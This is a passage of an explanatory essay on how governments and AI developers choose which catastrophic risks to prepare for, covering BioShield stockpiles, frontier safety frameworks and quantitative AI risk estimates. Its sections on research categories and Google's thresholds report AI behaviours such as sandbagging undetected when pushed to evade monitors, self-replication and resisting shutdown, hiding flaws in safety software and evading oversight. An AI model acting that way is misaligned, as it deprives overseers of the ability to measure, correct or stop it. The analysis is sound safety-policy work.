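Wargames are more informative about shortages and missing decisions. Hoffman cites a series of games about the Taiwan Strait in which the United States would probably have used up critical precision munitions in less than a week. Analysts can check such a finding against how many missiles are in storage and how fast ships and aircraft would fire them. The finding is also a reason to buy more missiles, whoever won the games. Davis, in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, recommends more wargames with human players alongside more use of simple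 models. The two complement each other because players can suggest a move that no model included, and analysts can then test it under many conditions.

### From a bioterrorism assessment to a stockpile

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, and five people died. The government then had to decide which biological weapons to prepare for, with very few past attacks to learn from. Agencies that rank natural diseases can study how a pathogen spreads, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also had to estimate which pathogen a terrorist would choose.

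A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of bioterrorism risk, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents. Analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram that follows an attack from the choice of agent through production and release to the medical response. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, and computer models estimated how many people would fall ill or die. DHS could then compare the agents by expected harm.

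Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can use a special fund to buy medicines and vaccines for the national stockpile, even before regulators have approved them. The homeland security secretary must first formally find that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent is a material threat to the population, serious enough to affect national security. HHS must then decide that the country needs a medicine or vaccine against it. Congress provided about $5.6bn for the first ten years, because companies had little reason to develop treatments that nobody else would buy.

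DHS has issued these findings for more than a dozen agents. They include anthrax, antibiotic-resistant anthrax, smallpox, plague, botulinum toxin, tularaemia, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, nerve agents, and radiological and nuclear materials. To help HHS decide how much to buy, DHS describes a severe but plausible attack and estimates how many people it would expose. Some of the largest early contracts were:

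| Product | Year | Amount ordered | Approximate contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New anthrax vaccine (VaxGen) | 2004 | 75m doses | $878m |
| Existing anthrax vaccine (BioThrax) | 2005–07 | 29m doses | $690m |
| Botulism antitoxin | 2006 | 200,000 doses | $363m |
| Smallpox vaccine for people who cannot safely take the older one | 2007 | 20m doses | $500m |
| Smallpox antiviral | 2011 | 1.7m courses | $433m |

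The largest of these orders produced nothing. VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market, missed a critical milestone in its contract. HHS ended the agreement in December 2006, according to *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The contract paid on delivery, so the government lost little money, but it lost two years of preparation. Some of the BioThrax already in the stockpile was due to start expiring in 2008. If a vaccine lasts four years, keeping a $690m stockpile up to date costs about $170m a year. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) still described the country as vulnerable to such attacks.

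A material threat finding is a yes-or-no decision, much like the one percent doctrine or the capability thresholds that AI developers use. The government can fund countermeasures against an agent that qualifies, but the finding doesn't rank that agent against the others. DHS also issued findings for anthrax and smallpox, and HHS signed the VaxGen contract, before the first risk assessment was complete.

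In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that DHS should not base decisions on that assessment until it had corrected the faults. The committee mainly objected that the event tree treated terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities, even though terrorists would respond to American defences. It also found the model needlessly complicated, given how little evidence there was for many of its inputs. DHS presented each agent's risk relative to the others, so readers could not tell how large the risks were, and the assessment did not show how much a vaccine or another measure would reduce them.

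A second committee reviewed the department's wider use of risk analysis in 2010. It found the methods for natural disasters adequate, but said none of the others were good enough yet to support decisions, partly because the department had not tested whether they were valid. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as useful headings for analysing terrorism risk, but warned that multiplying them could give misleading results when they affect one another.

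DHS kept the event tree and continued to update its assessments, while also supporting research on attackers who adapt. Defenders of the method argued that there is "no fundamental difference" between probabilities for terrorism and for earthquakes, because both depend on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox, who had both served on the 2008 committee, quote those words in order to rebut them. The defenders are right that an analyst can give a probability for anything, including an opponent's next move, but the analyst must then estimate it again for each defence the government is considering. A single probability for an anthrax attack cannot show whether buying anthrax vaccine would make terrorists choose plague.

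The estimates of harm are more reliable. The number of people who would inhale a given quantity of spores depends on the wind and the size of the crowd, and HHS can use that number to order medicine without knowing how likely the attack is. It can also reduce the problem of substitution by favouring products that work against several agents, such as broad-spectrum antibiotics.

The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, has widened its aims. Its latest five-year budget plan, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Multiyear Budget* (2026), covers accidental releases and a broader range of natural pathogens as well as known terrorist threats.

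Some earlier purchases had already proved useful in this way. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread through the United States in 2022, health officials used the newer smallpox vaccine against it. But most of the 20 million doses had expired, and only about 2,400 were ready in the domestic stockpile when the outbreak began, so officials had to bring in more from the manufacturer in Denmark. Doctors also tried the smallpox antiviral, but later trials found that it did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo.

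## How AI developers choose which dangers to prepare for

An AI developer rarely knows who will misuse its models or what they will attack, so most developers plan around what a model can do. They describe an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decide which safeguards a model with that ability needs. This resembles capabilities-based planning, in which Davis stopped trying to predict the next war and looked for tasks that many wars would share. Unlike the Pentagon, which was choosing abilities it wanted, a developer is describing abilities in its own product that could do harm.

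The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an unusually explicit rule for deciding which abilities to describe. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It promised a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but gave no date. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it released its Astra model in September, and does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

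### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI makes a danger a "tracked category", which it measures before each major release, only if the danger passes all five of these tests:

- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes leading from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
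- Net new: without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the same harm at the same cost, using tools like those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Three categories of danger meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up AI research). Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if its abilities would create an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

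A danger that fails a test can become a "research category". OpenAI then studies how the harm might happen and tries to develop ways to measure it, but does not have to set thresholds or prepare safeguards in the same way. There are five of these:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a safety test
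- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by hiding flaws in safety software
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Most of the five tests have a counterpart in an older method. "Plausible" serves roughly the same purpose as "reasonable" in a British reasonable worst-case scenario. "Severe" sets how large a threat must be to justify a response, which Randall wanted every precautionary rule to do. "Irremediable" resembles the ruin that Taleb and colleagues would never risk, although OpenAI applies the term to much smaller harms. "Net new" covers only the harm that AI adds, much as an economist counts only the losses that a dike prevents.

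None of the tests depends on how probable the danger is, so a plausible disaster would pass whether its chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

### Three dangers put through the tests

OpenAI has published its decisions on the three dangers below, but not a verdict on each test. The other rows apply its definitions.

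| Test | A novice makes a known pathogen | AI slowly manipulates public opinion | A model copies itself and resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the route to mass harm is unclear |
| Measurable | Yes, approximately | Only partly | Not well enough yet |
| Severe | Yes | Hard to show | Possibly |
| Net new | Yes | In scale and cost | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if nobody can remove the copies |
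| OpenAI's decision | Tracked category | Outside the framework | Research category |

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical threats if it gives someone with only a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail to get a novice through months of practical work, so OpenAI can follow its automated tests with slower ones, such as studies in real laboratories. These tests measure how much a model would help an attacker, so they don't depend on a record of past attacks.

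OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the danger did not fit the framework's criteria, including its definition of severe harm. The company also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways OpenAI addresses persuasion, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

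A large harm could fail OpenAI's tests if it happens slowly enough. Suppose chatbots persuade so many parents to refuse a vaccine that 40 more children die each month. After ten years, the 4,800 additional deaths would meet the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the deaths would be spread over a decade, and a good public health campaign in the second year could have prevented most of them. The harm would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, so OpenAI would not track it. The British government similarly puts slow-moving risks on a separate list of chronic risks.

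Self-replication comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria for the dangers it tracks. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit enough crimes to cause severe harm. The company made this a research category because it had not yet worked out well enough how the harm would happen. The definition also excludes models that rely on abilities OpenAI already tracks. It could therefore cover a model that spread by renting computers with money from fraud, but not one that spread by hacking, which would come under cybersecurity.

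### Dangers that nobody can measure

Four of the five tests are about the danger itself, but "measurable" depends mostly on how advanced the science of testing is, so a danger can fail that test without being any less likely or harmful.

Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people in a given year, and researchers have a good test for only one of them. Both have an expected loss of 100 deaths a year, but under its rule, OpenAI would track only the one with the test. If the chance of the other rose to 5%, its expected loss would rise to 500 deaths a year, and OpenAI still wouldn't track it.

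In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, even though they plainly meet the definition of severe harm. One reason was that much of the necessary information is secret, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Another was that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The need for materials and equipment would justify a low priority even if OpenAI had a perfect test, whereas the secrecy shows only that OpenAI doesn't know how much its models would help.

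Ease of measurement also affects Anthropic's choices. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company evaluates only whether AI could automate AI research, partly because that is easier to assess than the other fields. Its better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

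There is still a good argument for the "measurable" test. Engineers are meant to stop and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and they cannot do that if nobody can tell whether it has. Making a danger a research category at least commits OpenAI to working on a way to measure it.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is one area where this work has produced results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection. This does not show that Astra would do so on its own initiative, but it raises doubts about other tests, because a model that can hide an ability could make a tracked danger hard to measure again. For models that sandbag, OpenAI's framework suggests assuming the highest ability that a cautious reading of the results allows.

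OpenAI could use the same approach for other dangers that lack a good test, by assuming that a model has the dangerous ability until someone shows otherwise. This would be expensive if the assumption halted a product, but OpenAI could afford it if it only required more monitoring. OpenAI promises to review its research categories periodically but sets no deadline for producing a test. A danger could therefore stay in a research category for years because nobody has paid to develop one.

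### How Google, Anthropic and Meta choose

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, starts with the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, Google works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need and calls this a critical capability level. This approach is the closest parallel to Davis's method because it derives the abilities from the scenarios.

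Google sets critical levels in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. It groups the last area with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In April 2026 Google added "tracked" capability levels for abilities that could cause significant harm but fall below its critical levels. (OpenAI uses "tracked" for its most serious categories.) One tracked level covers help with smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the danger periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it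 considers the remaining risk unacceptable.

A second threshold makes the system less abrupt. With only one, a model that barely crosses it goes from needing no special precautions to needing all of them. The American government's material threat findings have the same drawback.

Google and OpenAI reached different decisions on manipulation from rather similar reasoning. Like OpenAI, Google believes that the harm would be slow and that society could defend itself. It uses these points to argue against the most expensive security measures, but keeps manipulation on its list and labels the threshold "exploratory". Google's choice seems better, since its staff must at least consider manipulation when they assess a new frontier model. But the choice won't make much difference until they have a reliable way to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

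The companies also have to decide what to compare a new model with. Google defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model would add to a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. But when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, both also consider what rival models already make possible.

Whether a developer prepares for a danger can depend on the baseline it uses to measure the added risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack was 1% before generative AI, existing models have raised it to 3%, and a new model would raise it to 3.1%. Compared with the original 1%, AI would have added 2.1 percentage points, so the danger is worth preparing for. Compared with today's 3%, the new model adds only 0.1 points, and its developer might conclude that weak safeguards are enough. If ten developers each reason this way, the chance rises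 to 4%, though none thinks it has done much harm. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising that if it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, it will announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds, in the version in force since July 2026, include:

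- help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19
- misaligned AI in a position to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely
- the automation of research, including AI research

The research threshold has an unusually exact definition. A company's models reach it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if AI progress doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, progress normally makes AI training nine times as effective each year, so doubling the speed would bring two years' progress in one and make training 81 times as effective.

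For the other thresholds, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached them. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, which resembles the burden-of-proof version of the precautionary principle. This lets Anthropic include sabotage by misaligned AI without waiting for a good test. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument. Its recommendations are for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow them on its own.

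In its Frontier AI Framework of 2025, Meta started with catastrophes it wanted to prevent, involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and worked back to the events that could lead to them. It then asked whether one of its models would uniquely enable those events. This method is much like a reverse stress test in which failure means a catastrophe for the public. Planners who use it can add a new route to a known catastrophe fairly easily, but they have to think of the catastrophe first.

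OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five tests, and four of them closely match Meta's criteria. Meta had no separate criterion for the remaining test, "measurable", but it did want threat scenarios it could simulate.

### The dangers that laws name

Developers' own lists of dangers are voluntary, but some governments now specify dangers that developers must address. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In the European Union, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

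OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet these requirements. It covers all four European risks, including manipulation, which the company had dropped from its own framework a year earlier. It also has a separate category for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, or the model acts on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

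The legal definition of harm is also much broader. In line with California's law, OpenAI's second framework includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1bn of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

| Framework | How bad the harm must be | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
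| OpenAI's framework for legal duties (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1bn in one incident | The four European risks |
| Google (2026) | "Severe", with lower levels for "significant" harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic (2026) | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |

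These definitions differ widely. Covid-19 caused more than 7 million reported deaths, about 140,000 times California's minimum. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did an estimated $10bn of damage worldwide. Similar losses caused by an AI system would be well above California's threshold, provided they counted as property damage, but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's framework. Even California's threshold is high by the standards of ordinary emergency planning, though not extreme. On the British register, 51 deaths would score only 3 out of 5.

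The minimum financial loss that counts as serious became at least a hundred times smaller under the law, but the abilities that qualify for OpenAI's upper tiers barely changed. OpenAI's framework for its legal duties divides abilities into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the top two repeat the High and Critical thresholds from the company's own framework almost word for word, and those for cyberattacks are very similar.

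A reasonable explanation is that the same ability can matter under both definitions, since a novice with a working pathogen might kill 60 people or 60,000, depending on the pathogen and the response. But some models might help an attacker kill 60 people without helping with a larger attack. OpenAI would probably put such a model in the lowest tier, alongside models that add little to what is already public.

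Developers may still have no way to measure a danger after it is added to a law. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That could well be true for influence operations, because investigators can look for groups of accounts that are working together. OpenAI has set three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier can do the work of a human expert and reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. A model in the third can work alone for long periods, and no one can rule out that it has escaped control. OpenAI says that these tiers may change substantially, except for the parts on self-improvement.

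California's rule also has a gap, because it counts only harm from a single incident. In the invented vaccine example, 40 children die each month, or 4,800 over ten years, but it would be hard to identify one incident that killed more than 50. The European code covers this case better because it names manipulation directly.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union, so those laws are not independent evidence that the companies' lists of dangers are right. When a developer's list and a government's list agree, one may have copied the other. Their differences, such as the one on manipulation, are more informative.

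### What critics say is missing

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's rules apply only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The first version of the rules, from 2023, was broader and included a promise to keep searching for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody yet knew about. Mowshowitz argues that the whole point of an "unknown unknowns" category is to cover dangers without anyone having to identify them first.

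Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line had the same purpose but gave planners little they could act on. An AI developer has more options, because some safeguards work against many dangers. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 checks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It could detect a model doing something that no threshold covers, but it would not help much with a danger that looks like normal use, such as slow persuasion.

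Mowshowitz also regretted that OpenAI had removed its two lower levels, Low and Medium. They had little direct effect on what the company could release, but he thought they helped people see how quickly a model was approaching the dangerous levels. Google's new tracked levels partly serve this purpose.

Another criticism is about the safeguards required once a danger is on the list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. For biological weapons, the High threshold requires protection against malicious users and thieves. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls, even though a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to sabotage it.

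The criticism fairly describes the main thresholds. OpenAI's section on long-range autonomy does suggest a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, but only as a "potential response". The company has since gone further in practice and now says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

AI developers keep their lists short partly to focus on the most severe dangers. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention proportionate to their size, and that it handles many smaller harms in other ways. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and covers legal duties and everyday misuse in separate documents. Each extra category also requires staff to build tests, run them on new models and check the safeguards, so a company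 that tried to track 30 dangers might test all of them badly.

This is a good defence when another team is responsible for the dangers left off the list. OpenAI has people who investigate influence operations, so persuasion is not ignored, although executives do not have to consider it under the framework before they release a model. The defence is weaker for self-replication. The only potential response OpenAI lists is to make it a tracked category, and OpenAI does not say what evidence would lead it to do so.

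## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

OpenAI's five tests leave out probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that other developers also mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A planner needs a probability to apply an expected-value rule, and must at least know whether the probability is above or below the cutoff to apply a return-period standard. Researchers have tried to estimate these probabilities for AI by building them up from detailed scenarios and by surveying experts.

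### Building an estimate step by step

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, is one of the most detailed attempts. The researchers start by writing a scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking a small company, and split it into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. They first do this for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical records, and then estimate how AI would change each part.

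The second step uses tests of AI models. An expert assumes that one task from a hacking test is the hardest a model can reliably do, then estimates, for example, how likely a gang with that model would be to write working malware. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. When a new model comes out, researchers can look up its test results and find the matching risk estimate.

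Finally, a computer picks a random value for each part from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times using different experts' ranges. This produces a range of estimates for the yearly damage.

### A worked example: ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into companies with yearly revenues of $10m–50m, steal their files, lock their computers and demand a ransom.

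The researchers estimated that about 700 criminal teams rent ransomware from its developers, and that 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40% of the gangs attack companies this small, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

The number of attempts was harder to pin down. The gangs' working hours suggested 150 a year each, their known successes suggested 350, and the income they would need to stay motivated suggested 400. The researchers chose 200. An attack has nine uncertain steps, with chances of success from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the files. Together these give a 6.4% chance of success. The average victim loses about $0.8m, most of it in recovery costs, because only about 30% of victims pay the ransom.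 So:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8m = about $102m a year

As a check, the researchers calculated what the gangs would earn. If everyone in the ransomware business earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600m a year, which is fairly close to the actual 2024 total of $813m. This comparison tests only the estimate without AI.

With AI, the yearly damage came out as follows.

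| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |
| A model that can do every task in the hacking tests | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. Models have improved so much since late 2025 that the second row may now be the better guide.

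The ranges in the table show how unsure the experts are about losses in an average year, whereas the loss curves that insurers get from catastrophe models show how much losses vary from year to year. This means $1.75bn is not the loss to expect in the worst year out of 20, and a regulator could not use the table to find a 1-in-200 loss. Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate the total when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

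The figures in the table came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented experts. The researchers had approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part, enough to cover just the ransomware scenario out of the nine scenarios. On that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more, in places by over ten times as much.

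The simulated experts expected late-2025 AI to increase the damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduce it in two: ransomware attacks on large companies and spying by the most capable states. They argued that AI tools might hinder highly skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages regardless of what AI does, so the apparent reductions may come from the method.

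The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders do not improve. The first assumption makes the estimates too high if safeguards work. But if an AI model hides its abilities during testing, or the testers fail to bring them out, the estimates for every scenario will be too low.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks, finding the steps where defenders could do the most good, and pinpointing where experts disagree. In one trial, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer of cybercrime estimates can recall many past cases, which isn't possible for an AI catastrophe.

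One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a SaferAI post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that so many steps were worth the trouble and guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better. The reply acknowledged that experts had questioned whether some test tasks were relevant to the crimes they were estimating, and said that the team was adding other evidence.

A GovAI study, Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), comes closer to the direct approach. It asked experts about worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The experts' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10bn of damage in 2026 roughly tripled on the assumption that AI with the relevant ability became widely available. Under the same assumption, their estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold,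 to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. But the tripling still gives developers a reason to test for the ability, even if nobody is sure of the original probability.

### What carries over from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by tracing the sequences of failures that could lead to one. They know roughly how often pumps, valves and generators break down, and they combine these rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method does not transfer directly to AI, because an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates and can find new ways to fail. The paper compares such a model to a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

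Their version keeps the sequences but drops the failure rates. Assessors trace how each of a model's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use might lead to harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands spanning powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. They combine the results in a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating the likelihood of harm by multiplying three probabilities: that the model has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses this ability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. Suppose an assessor puts the first between 10% and 100% and the other two between 1% and 10% each. The product then ranges from 0.001% to 1%. These ranges avoid false precision, but the assessor cannot say whether the probability of harm is above or below 1 in 200, or even 1 in 10,000.

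The two methods also differ in how much they cover. Wisakanto and colleagues try to search the whole range of dangers, which Murray and colleagues warn could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Murray and colleagues study a few scenarios closely, but cannot add these up to get the total risk, which a company needs when deciding whether to release a model.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations use probability estimates. Besides these estimates, each industry requires firm guarantees against the events it considers unacceptable. The designers of a reactor, for example, must show that it could cope with a sudden break in its largest cooling pipe, however unlikely that is.

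AI developers cannot yet offer guarantees of this kind, because they train a model rather than design its internal logic piece by piece. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that can be proved safe. Until that research succeeds, an AI developer that copied the nuclear industry's probabilities would still lack the guarantees that the industry combines with them.

### How the errors combine

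An estimate built from several uncertain parts is more uncertain than any of them. Consider an invented case with four factors. Someone makes a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe with AI about once every two years. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the developer's safeguards, then a 10% chance of working, and then a 20% chance that the authorities fail to contain it. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is:

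0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Suppose each factor is uncertain threefold either way, meaning that there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If the four errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The multiplying factor for the combined error is then 3 raised to the square root of the number of factors. If all four errors run in the same direction, nothing cancels:

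independent errors: 3^√4 = 3² = 9

errors that run together: 3⁴ = 81

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 111 |
| Errors that run together | 1 in 81,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

The central estimate is well below 1 in 200. But if the errors are independent, the high estimate is above 1 in 200, so the planner cannot be sure the risk meets that standard. The risk more clearly fails a 1-in-10,000 standard, because even the low estimate, 1 in 9,000, is slightly above it. If the errors are correlated, the planner cannot be confident about whether the risk meets either standard.

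In estimates of AI risk, errors in the different factors are likely to be in the same direction. Someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will probably underestimate how many people attempt an attack, how often they get past the safeguards and how often the attack works. The factors can also influence one another. Murray and colleagues note that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but their models don't include this effect.

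An expected-value rule works better under this uncertainty than a fixed probability threshold does. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1trn and a safeguard would halve its probability. On the central estimate, the safeguard avoids $500m a year in expected losses. If the errors are independent, that figure ranges from about $56m to $4.5bn, so a safeguard that costs $50m a year is worth buying even at the low end.

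A safeguard that costs $1bn a year is a harder choice, because it costs twice what it saves on the central estimate. But high estimates pull up the average, as they did for scenario D. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about 2.4 times the central one, and the safeguard saves $1.2bn a year. The developer's decision then depends on probabilities well above its best guess, which it knows least about.

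### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for probabilities without building a model. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts from 37 countries anonymously answered up to three rounds of questions. After each round, they saw the others' answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

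The researchers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, the experts split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in financial losses, or comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy.

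If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. If organizations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

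A standard of 1 in 200 per year allows a chance of about 2.5% over five years. If the experts are right, all 24 risks would exceed that limit, even after those efforts.

That conclusion calls for caution, partly because the definition of catastrophe covers very different events. Losses of $100bn over five years are much easier to imagine than a million deaths, especially from risks such as unemployment, and the survey does not show which kind of harm each expert had in mind. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10bn but raised it because some of the risks already cause that much damage every year.

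The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. Some volunteered, and of the 826 people invited through the two channels that the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. The experts also rated the fields they work in, which they may consider unusually dangerous. Studies of long-range forecasts have found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

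Readers also cannot add up the 18 risks to get a combined probability, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask for. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. The true figure must be closer to the middle, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

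Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though these were for a catastrophe that killed 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is too imprecise for a return-period standard, because a tenfold reduction would take a 10% risk to 1%, from well above the 2.5% threshold to below it.

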